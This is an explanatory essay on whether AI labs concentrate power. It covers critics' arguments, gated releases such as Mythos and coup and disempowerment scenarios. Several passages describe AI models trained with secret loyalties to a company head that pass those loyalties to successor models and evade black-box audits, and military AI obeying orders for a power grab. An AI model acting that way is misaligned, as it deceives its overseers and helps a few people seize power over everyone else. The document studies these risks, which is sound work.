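# Do AI labs concentrate power by releasing AI fast and building the protections against it?

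## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Critics of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that these companies gain power both by releasing systems that disrupt society and by building the protections society then needs. Providing the protections, they argue, leaves the companies in charge of who may use AI and on what terms. Versions of the argument go back to at least 2023. By 2026, privacy scholars, opponents of corporate monopoly, open-source engineers and the heads of some AI companies were all making it. The company heads usually made it about a rival.

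In this debate, an AI lab is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it gives useful answers. Anyone who has the finished weights has the model. Most labs keep the weights of their best models on their own machines and sell access. Customers send their requests to those machines, so the lab can read a request, refuse it or close the customer's account.

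The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them without permission. According to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026), nearly all the major Chinese developers do this. Anthropic had published no weights by August 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Much of the dispute is about the control a company has when it keeps its weights private, because it can then cut off competitors as well as terrorists.

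The protections in dispute, which go here by the name of protective infrastructure, are of four kinds:

- Gated release: the developer gives a model, or its riskiest functions, only to users it has approved. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattack, only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies, in an effort called Project Glasswing.
- Checks on users: the developer screens what people ask for. Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, hands requests on risky topics to a weaker model, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes.
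- Identity verification: a company confirms who, or what, is behind an account. World ID, from a venture that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, uses iris scans to show that an account belongs to a unique human, a credential known as proof of personhood.
- Resilience funding: a lab or its foundation pays to help society withstand harm from AI. The OpenAI Foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion in a year on a group of causes that includes "AI resilience", according to its announcement, which the newsletter *AI 161 Part 2* quotes.

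### The argument, premise by premise

Critics seldom write the argument out in full. Its steps are these:

1. AI labs release AI faster than society can adapt.
2. The labs build or fund the protections themselves.
3. Those protections give the labs control over access, data, identity or rules.
4. Checks on the labs do not grow to match.

Therefore power and surveillance concentrate in the labs' hands.

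Some of the best testimony that AI is advancing faster than society can adapt comes from people at the labs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei worries that even policymakers' latest moves are at least a year behind the technology. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. These worries are informed, but they aren't measurements. A record of society coping would refute the premise, for example if network operators patched the flaws a new model finds before attackers exploited them, or if legislators acted before a harm had spread. Altman conceded in August 2026, in the interview that Wheatley covered, that society and the economy will take longer to adapt to AI than he once thought. He may have meant that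 firms are slow to take AI up, which would leave more time to prepare, or that they are slow to adjust to it, which would restate the premise.

One innocent explanation for why labs build the protections themselves is that they see the dangers first. Academic researchers Asawa and Gonzalez observe in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026) that frontier labs make the safety argument most often because they have the best view of what their models can do. The premise that labs build the protections would fail if public agencies, independent institutes or security firms turned out to do most of the protecting. In the United States, the evidence is mixed. An executive order of June 2, 2026 provided for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but the same administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the government's main civilian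 cybersecurity agency, as the Stimson Center notes.

The argument depends most on its third premise, about control, which has to be tested separately for each kind of protection. In a gated release, the lab chooses who gets access. Checks on users let the lab read requests and decide which ones to answer fully. Whoever runs an identity system may be able to keep personal data or shut people out. A grant for pandemic protection gives the donor no comparable control. Refuting the premise would require examples of protections that work without letting their builder veto users, store personal data or help write the rules. The premise would also be weaker if the control lapsed quickly. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, restricting access to a dangerous model provides little more than a head start.

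The premise is false if someone outside the labs can stop or reverse their decisions, and if that ability grows about as fast as the decisions grow in importance. Some of that ability clearly exists. On June 12, 2026, the White House put Fable 5 and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. The episode is evidence against the view that labs are unchecked, but the Stimson Center asks whether the motives were political, so it does little to reassure anyone who fears concentrated power. Other evidence supports the premise. Altman has endorsed working through the democratic process, but his company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for frontier developers, which the governor then vetoed. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* sets the two side by side.

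Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion goes further than they do in two ways. First, surveillance means the systematic collection of information about people by someone able to use it against them, and only some protections collect such information. Glasswing, for example, admitted companies, so it would be hard to call it surveillance of the public. Second, labs may be growing powerful for reasons unrelated to protection. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, points out that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, that the necessary computing power is increasingly scarce, and that a few closed labs have gathered much of the talent. A lab with no safety programme would keep all those advantages. To blame the protections, a critic has to show that power would be less concentrated without them, which is much harder than showing that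 it is concentrated.

### An accident, an incentive or a scheme

People who accept the conclusion can mean very different things by it. On the mildest reading, nobody planned the result. Amodei holds something like this view of his own industry. He told an interviewer that power is concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident", and attributed this partly to chance in who ended up leading the companies that grew (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

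A stronger version of the claim is that concentration is a predictable result, though nobody's goal. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes that the drift towards concentration comes "not by design, but because of the incentives" of a few organizations and individuals. A lab that has spent billions on a model needs revenue, so it has a reason to release early. It can also justify a safeguard to investors more easily if the safeguard hinders rivals than if it helps them. These incentives can operate even if everyone involved is sincere. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself. He adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was by then winning the race it proposed to slow.

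The strongest version of the claim is that labs concentrate power deliberately. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that Amodei had always hyped the dangers so that open models would become illegal "and he would stay in control". According to Faisal, Anthropic replies that it never sought a ban.

Evidence that power is concentrating cannot settle which of these readings is right, because all three predict it. Five companies' share of computing power, revenue or government contracts could rise every year because of a lucky start, commercial pressure or a conspiracy. Evidence favours one explanation over another only where the two predict different things. Signs of a scheme might include internal messages in which executives admit that a danger is invented, a lab rejecting an equally safe protection because it would have had to give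 up control, or a lab keeping a restriction long after the stated reason for it had gone.

The closest thing to such a test came with the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model notified users when it handed a request to its weaker predecessor, but switched silently if it detected distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Researchers protested, and by June 11 Anthropic had apologized and made the switch visible, according to the Stimson Center. The episode fits the incentive reading well, because a covert safeguard against copying protects a company's lead at least as directly as it protects the public. It fits the scheme reading less well, because Anthropic gave way within two days, although a schemer under pressure might do the same. Konwinski considers the motive irrelevant: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make."

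Both sides also cite the labs' public statements, which are weaker evidence than they seem. Amodei told his interviewer that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest" (Angelo). The technology critic Paris Marx argues the opposite in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), which treats predictions of disaster as a way to impress investors. Anthropic has prospered while issuing warnings, but that does not show that it prospered because of them. A lab's request to be regulated does not prove good faith either. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, including his own, but the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that this proposal could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they should restrain. Amodei has answered, in an exchange on X, that concentrating AI through regulation or distributing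 it widely is a false choice, since many people see regulation as a constraint on corporate power.

The word "deliberate" is ambiguous here. Nobody disputes that Anthropic restricted Mythos deliberately, but LeCun alleges that the aim was control and safety was the pretext. Altman has described a case in between. In the August interview, he said some people are so frightened of losing control of AI that they "feel a need to protect the world" and will trade away liberty for safety (Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei). Such people would concentrate power on purpose and with good intentions, but the result would be no easier to reverse.

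### Who argues it, and where the critics disagree

Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert then at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, made an early version of the claim about Worldcoin, the iris-scanning project behind what is now World ID. "One Altman entity manufactures a problem, and the other sells a solution", she said in *Sam Altman’s role ‘not expected to change’ at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin* (Schwartz, 2023). The problem was software that passes for a person online. Renieris identified a conflict of interest, and her point doesn't depend on any claim about Altman's motives. The chronology would also make a deliberate plan hard to argue. Altman co-founded Worldcoin in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, with a cryptocurrency and a future universal basic income in mind, and the company only began to present its scans as something like an AI safety check in 2023.

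The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) makes a broader case, based on who owns the things AI depends on. A few large technology firms control the data, the computing power and the routes to customers, so challengers such as OpenAI and Anthropic relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google as they grew. The report argues that the industry's belief that bigger models are better is convenient for the firms that can afford to build them. It treats safety mainly as a matter of self-assessment, with the industry "grading its own homework". Parts of the analysis are out of date. The institute wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed or were in sight, but by September 2026 Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row, as Karpf mentions. Its doubts about whether the technology works look even weaker after Mythos. But the institute also said that its case holds whether or not AI works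 well, and it is right, because a useful product makes its owner more powerful, if anything.

Konwinski, writing in mid-2026, comes closest to the four-step argument. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he understands why people want to restrict it. But he objects that restriction lets a handful of private companies decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may pursue, while the universities whose discoveries made the models possible have little access to them. He also thinks this makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find and report mistakes. He proposes a well-funded open research commons.

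LeCun worries about the flow of information. In a 2026 keynote at a United Nations open-source event, he argued that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants and that every assistant is biased in some way. Democracy therefore needs a diversity of assistants, he said, for the same reason it needs a diversity of newspapers (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). CFA Institute (2026) quotes him calling the capture of information by a few companies with proprietary systems "the biggest risk I see in the future of AI".

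These critics disagree most deeply over whether the danger is real. LeCun told the UN audience that the risks of cyberattack and bioweapons are "very widely overstated", and he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. If he is right, most of the restrictions could be dropped. But if the danger is real, as Konwinski believes, somebody has to decide who gets access to the most dangerous systems, and the dispute is over who should decide. Sceptics can point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to ProMarket, OpenAI at first held it back as too dangerous, then released it without the large-scale harm the company had feared. On cyberattack, at least, the events of 2026 support Konwinski's view. Even the Stimson Center, which opposes long-term restrictions on access, accepts that Mythos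 turned a predicted risk into an actual one and that temporarily restricting access may have been the right choice.

They also disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants open platforms everywhere and believes the market is already heading there. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a commons that trains more frontier researchers. Tim Scott, writing from the left, thinks open weights are no remedy at all. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that easily customized models would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life while leaving corporate power where it is. He notes that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories of a July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. AI Now would go further, abandoning the present course of large-scale AI altogether and relying on organized labour, antitrust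 cases and firm legal limits. On that view, training more frontier researchers, as Konwinski proposes, would seem to add to the problem.

Some people who warn about concentration of power also have a stake in the debate. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in August 2026 that the danger lay in someone monopolizing AI. Platformer contrasted this with his apparent lack of worry about losing control of it. LeCun chairs a new AI company and helped start a project that would train an open model across many countries. These interests don't make them wrong, but a critic who gives less weight to Amodei's warnings because they are self-interested should do the same with theirs.

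### The arsonist who sells fire extinguishers

People who make this complaint often compare AI labs to an arsonist who sells fire extinguishers. The comparison assumes the strongest reading of the complaint without arguing for it. An arsonist wants the fire, which is of no use to anyone else. But hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI models, and much of the harm that gated release is meant to prevent would come from third parties who misuse the models.

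Makers of cars and drugs are a fairer comparison. They too sell products that can kill, and they pay for crash tests, airbags and clinical trials. Most people think they should, because otherwise the public would have to pay. The second premise is only that labs build protections against their own products, and that alone is no reason to criticize them. For the criticism to hold, AI would have to differ from cars and drugs in some way.

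One possible difference is who has the final say. A drug company pays for its trials, but Asawa and Gonzalez write that validation and approval "don't depend solely on the company", because regulators, advisory bodies and outside researchers also take part. AI labs had no equivalent in mid-2026. Outside evaluators existed, but the labs still decided who got access, when, and how much of the findings became public. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and asks for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. He thereby effectively concedes that the comparison did not yet hold. He adds that AI companies, like governments, could use the technology to seize power and also need checks.

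Gated access and checks on users can also let an AI lab see who is using its product and block particular people, which a seat belt manufacturer can't do with drivers. Even the drug comparison reflects badly on the maker if it also designs the rules for newcomers. The Washington Examiner imagines pharmaceutical companies writing an approval process for generic drugs so costly that no generic ever reaches the market.

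The four kinds of protection differ in how much their provider profits as the danger grows. The link is strongest for proof of personhood, because demand for it rises as AI becomes harder to tell from people, and Altman has been involved in both businesses. It is weakest for resilience grants, since the donor spends money and sells nothing. Even there, critics suspect that the donor benefits in another way. When the OpenAI Foundation announced its plans, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the effect "opposition-capture", meaning that a lab does good things and gains some immunity from its critics. The journalist Kelsey Piper disliked the idea that doing good could be worse than doing something useless merely because it makes a company harder to criticize. *AI 161 Part 2* reproduces the exchange, and Piper has the stronger argument as far as the grants go. Somebody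 could check separately whether critics who take the money stop criticizing the lab.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a world where oil companies and environmental campaigners belong to one community and go to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg might tire of protest and become a coal baron. This fits Habryka's worry better than the comparison with arson does. Nobody in Alexander's world starts a fire, but the people best placed to raise the alarm work closely with the people they would be raising it about.

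## How could AI concentrate power?

Most researchers who study how AI could concentrate power begin with labour, whereas critics of the AI labs blame the protections the labs build. Anyone who wanted to build a bomb, run a vast company or overthrow a government has so far needed help from many people, who could refuse. That help would be unnecessary if AI did the work instead.

### The people who can refuse

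Leaders of large projects have had to win over many people, or at least not repel them. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. Today's autocrats also need people to carry out repression, and many people will not do the cruellest things, as Amodei pointed out in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

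Soldiers matter most to this question because they can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A general plotting a coup therefore has to worry about whether anyone will obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with preventing nuclear war and asks whether military AI would allow the same kind of disobedience. It also suggests that countries might be safer if they insisted that their enemies keep humans in command.

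80,000 Hours notes that the printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and that factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. Each of those machines replaced a few kinds of work, but AI could replace many at once. Nobody knows how soon this could happen. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every human task by 2047 and every human occupation by 2116. The two questions are almost the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart, so the dates deserve little trust. But AI could concentrate power even without full automation, because a ruler who can replace the police and part of the army has much less reason to fear that people will refuse orders.

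### Three routes

80,000 Hours describes three ways automated labour could concentrate power. Someone could use AI to seize control of an institution illegitimately, which researchers call a power grab. Someone could grow so rich from AI that existing institutions no longer constrain them. Or most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organize against it, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference.

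In the most extreme economic scenario, one company or country monopolizes advanced AI and outgrows the rest of the world combined. No company yet earns 1% of world income. If one did, and its income then grew by 50% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would still need about 24 years to reach a 99% share, which would give rivals and regulators time to break the monopoly. Faster growth would shorten the wait, but 80,000 Hours itself calls such scenarios speculative. In a milder scenario, AI companies have no monopoly but pay most of a government's taxes, which gives the government a reason to put their interests before those of voters.

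Interference with public understanding can be unintentional. Labs might keep their most capable systems secret for good security reasons, and progress might be too fast for outsiders to follow. People who rely on AI for advice might get answers that favour its maker, either because the company trained the model that way or because nobody checked. Companies could also use AI to tailor a lobbying campaign to each member of Congress, though how well AI persuades people is an empirical question. 80,000 Hours considers this route the least studied of the three and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration of power on its own.

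The routes are more dangerous together. Control of a government or a leading lab makes it easier to get rich and to control information. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier, and a public that can't tell what is going on can't stop either. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which gains an early lead and wins three of the nine seats on a council in charge of American AI. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, ordinary people's AI advisers argue for the merger, and the proposal fails. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but Apex gets much of its influence by supplying the systems that keep AI secure, which is close to what critics allege about the real labs.

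### AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues give the most detailed account of an AI-enabled power grab. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and they expect it to be plentiful. They use an estimate that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed only as many operations as the brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion digital workers, day and night.

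One danger is that this workforce would be openly loyal to an officeholder. A president can argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and it is hard to write rules for when the AI should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, for example, two authorities might disagree about which orders are legal. Developers would have to decide in advance which authority the AI should obey, and in a war they might have little time to do it. If they chose the president, the AI would carry out an order that human soldiers would question.

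AI could also be secretly loyal to the head of the company that builds it. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI and tells it to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually an army buys some of them. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of skilled work, which colleagues would probably have noticed. Outside inspectors might not notice. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reported that outside audits detected few of the loyalties planted in test models, while checks of the training data reliably detected the tampering. But the lab holds the training data, so inspectors can run the reliable check only if the company they suspect cooperates.

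Lastly, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. Training costs keep rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI models. Inside a lab, many employees can use the newest models, but executives could reserve later ones for themselves, citing security or productivity. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of an unreleased model and begin to pursue their own aims.

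Davidson and colleagues expect labs to withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons. Restricting access this way protects the public but also gives insiders an advantage, so the research on coups overlaps with the critics' argument here. This worry is different from Konwinski's complaint about shutting out researchers, though. Restrictions that keep out terrorists do little to help a coup if the people with access are numerous and independent enough to watch one another.

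The value of a head start depends on how fast AI progresses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers two groups on the same growth path, one slightly ahead. The ratio between them stays constant if growth is exponential, but widens if the growth rate itself increases. A three-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable when capabilities double every year, and eight times as capable when they double every month. Progress might become that fast if AI took over AI research, with each generation of models building the next.

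Someone with these advantages could stage a coup using military AI that was designed to obey them, secretly made to serve them, or hacked. These methods would work only if armies had already deployed autonomous weapons widely. With enough AI, the plotter could instead build weapons in secret, without human workers who might raise the alarm. The force might not need to be large, since in some past coups a few battalions succeeded by keeping other troops from intervening.

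A coup may not be the most likely path to concentrated power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now erode more often through leaders in office accumulating power than through classic coups. Davidson and colleagues also consider how AI could help a head of government find legal loopholes, target opponents and replace civil servants. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that AI strengthens a state while making its rulers depend on whoever provides the AI. That dependence might restrain a would-be autocrat, or give the provider a share of the power.

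Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotter initially wants much less power than they later seek, and may come to believe that someone has to take over to prevent a catastrophe. They explain how a plot could succeed, but don't say how many people would go that far or whether anyone is plotting now.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. People keep institutions on their side partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Such an economy serves people fairly well without anyone planning it, because people do the work and then spend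 the wages.

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and apply the law with some discretion. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens, and an automated police force could stop a protest before it started. Elections might continue even as politicians relied on AI to choose which laws to pass and to interpret existing ones.

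Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a state with human soldiers fears a neighbour that has replaced its own with AI. Kulveit and colleagues think people would struggle to reverse course even if they noticed, because the companies that profit could spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion.

In the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe, a few humans end up in power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, even the owners of AI might lose control, once AI makes decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. If that happened, power would not have concentrated in the labs, because their executives would have lost it too, though later than everyone else.

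*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on revenue, comparing AI with oil. States that live mainly on oil or minerals, known as rentier states, often neglect their people because better schools don't increase that revenue. Drago and Laine expect other governments to face the same temptation once their income comes from AI companies instead of citizens' work. The labs would be the new rentiers, collecting a fee on labour throughout the economy.

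According to *The Intelligence Curse*, the curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries' government revenue looks more like that of oil states. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

Drago and Laine give the best counterexamples to their own argument. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. One explanation is that Oman's rulers feared a revolt and bought support with public services. Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove that fear, since it could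 spot nearly any threat early and drones could defeat an armed uprising.

Norway is a stronger counterexample. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are so well governed. But the research they cite found that states which were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere, and the American labs at the centre of this dispute are in a long-established democracy. The oil comparison is therefore a better guide to what AI might do to autocracies than to democracies, at least while democratic institutions work well. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar collapse of democratic institutions but calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

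### Who might use AI to take power

In his January essay, Amodei ranks the actors that might use AI to concentrate power by how much they worry him. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with competitive AI industries second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth.

The Chinese Communist Party comes first on the list because it already runs an autocracy with high-tech surveillance and because China is second only to the United States in AI. Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI against such regimes, but he fears that AI tools that need only a few operators could bypass the safeguards that stop an army from turning on its own citizens. Governments in the third group could seize the data centres in their countries, although most have no companies that can build frontier models.

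AI companies have the data centres, the models and the expertise, and some of them are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Amodei ranks them below the others, mainly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and admits that this is awkward for a chief executive to say. Much of what a company would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal, or at least very suspicious. Influencing its own users would be easier, and Amodei says the public should watch for it.

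Amodei has an interest in this ranking, because it supports a ban on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. There is still a good case for worrying most about governments, since they already have armies, police and prisons, but the case for worrying less about companies is weaker. A lab whose models ran a state's weapons would not need its own army, and Davidson and colleagues think the greatest danger of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects. The ranking also leaves out the possibility that a lab and a government act together.

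### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The experts scored the severity of risks in their own field from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They gave one score for a world where companies and governments carry on as before, and another for a world where they take practical, affordable precautions.

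Power centralization came fourth in severity at 3.47, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, the third-highest figure among the five most severe risks, and an 11% chance with precautions. The estimate for competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, fell further, from 17% to 7%. One expert called power centralization stubborn because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

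These numbers don't measure the odds of a coup. The study's definition combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who expected AI to enrich a few people could give it a high score without expecting anyone to seize a government. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, global authoritarian rule or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which Saeri and colleagues concede may not be equally bad. The 18% is an average of opinions, with a margin of error from 12% to 25%. The study does show that worry about concentrated power extends well beyond the labs' best-known opponents.

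In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's biggest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged power centralization as a risk. The sample leaves out several leading labs because they were not publicly traded. A lab can acknowledge the risk openly, as Amodei's essay does, but doing so does not by itself reduce the risk.

### Why power might stay distributed

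Much of the case for extreme concentration depends on AI speeding up AI research. 80,000 Hours accepts that this effect may be weak, in which case no lab could build and keep a large lead. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on the next models, and that it might be able to build its successors unaided within one to two years. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence that one lab will get far ahead, because rivals also use AI in their research and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Still, if progress accelerates, a lead of the same number of months will mean a larger difference in what the models can do.

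Rivals might also keep up if labs gained more from letting models compute for longer on each task than from training ever larger ones, because more companies could then afford to reach the frontier. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but think that executives or officials could still abuse their positions even with several competing labs. Amodei adds that the world could split into blocs, each with its own powerful AI and each repressing its own people. Competition between labs protects customers, who can switch suppliers, but does much less for the citizens of a state that has bought AI to use against dissidents.

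Existing institutions might also adapt. Nearly everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now, and 80,000 Hours expects the powerful to fight hard for their positions if they can tell what is happening. Someone planning to seize power might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. But 80,000 Hours argues that events may move too fast for voters and legislators to respond, and that ambitious leaders could remove safeguards that get in their way. Davidson and colleagues still believe that starting work on countermeasures early could make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low. The disagreement is mainly about whether institutions will cope without a special effort.

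*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a related objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this implausible because people interpret new technology, organize against it and sometimes change its course. The lab employees' letter of July 2026 is an example of this. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to wear it down. No case has yet settled the disagreement, because people have so far resisted AI that still needs human workers, and the theory is about what happens when AI no longer needs them.

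A last objection is that power may concentrate without causing a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow. They say that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. They add that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either.

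80,000 Hours tries to explain why a concentration of power through AI would be hard to correct. It argues that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers have little reason to stay that way once they are secure. Strikes and uprisings would no longer work against a government that needed neither workers nor soldiers, and AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died. 80,000 Hours also grants that such a world might be materially rich, and that a single developer might have less reason to cut corners on safety. Its explanation of why correction would fail is convincing for a fully automated state, but much less so for a country that still depends on human labour. Critics of the labs don't need this explanation, because they object to the concentration of power itself.

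### What today's labs could already do

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that all the risk factors they identified depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. Loyal armies and bureaucracies also require governments to hand over a lot of work to AI. Outgrowing the world economy, or ending a government's dependence on taxpayers, would also take much stronger AI and probably years of adoption.

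Exclusive access, by contrast, comes in degrees. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, labs were already using their models internally for months before releasing them. With Mythos, one lab has since held a capability that most of the world lacked in hacking, one of the fields on the paper's list. That is far from enough to overthrow a government, but it gave the company a say in who could defend themselves first. A lab could also bias its models' advice without any new technology, and enormous numbers of people already consult those models.

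Governments have less need to wait for advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of regime and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule also appear in democracies. These include central stores of personal data, too much trust in automated decisions and gaps in oversight, and none of them necessarily requires advanced or even very accurate AI. This supports Amodei's decision to rank governments above companies, at least in the near term.

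## Are AI labs releasing products faster than society can protect itself?

We can measure whether AI is arriving too fast for society to protect itself by comparing two lengths of time. The *defence time* runs from when a dangerous capability reaches people who might abuse it to when most of those at risk have a working defence. The *release interval* is the time between one such capability and the next. If a new capability arrives every 60 days and each defence takes 120, society will face an average of two unsolved problems at any moment (120 divided by 60, by Little's law from queueing theory). That may be bearable, but the number rises if releases speed up and defences don't.

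### Patching software against the clock

This question is easiest to test in computer security, because events there have dates. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Security researchers' disclosure deadlines give a rough idea of how long repairs take. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then waits up to 30 more before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. On that timetable, a flaw reported on April 7 would have a patch by July 6, and attackers would learn the details no earlier than August 5.

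Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, 63 days after Mythos, with a filter on risky requests. By late July, OpenAI had GPT-5.6, and US officials saw similar capabilities in it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials made OpenAI delay the full launch and split the model into restricted tiers. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open-weight models trail by six to nine months. If that is right, anyone could download a comparable model between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

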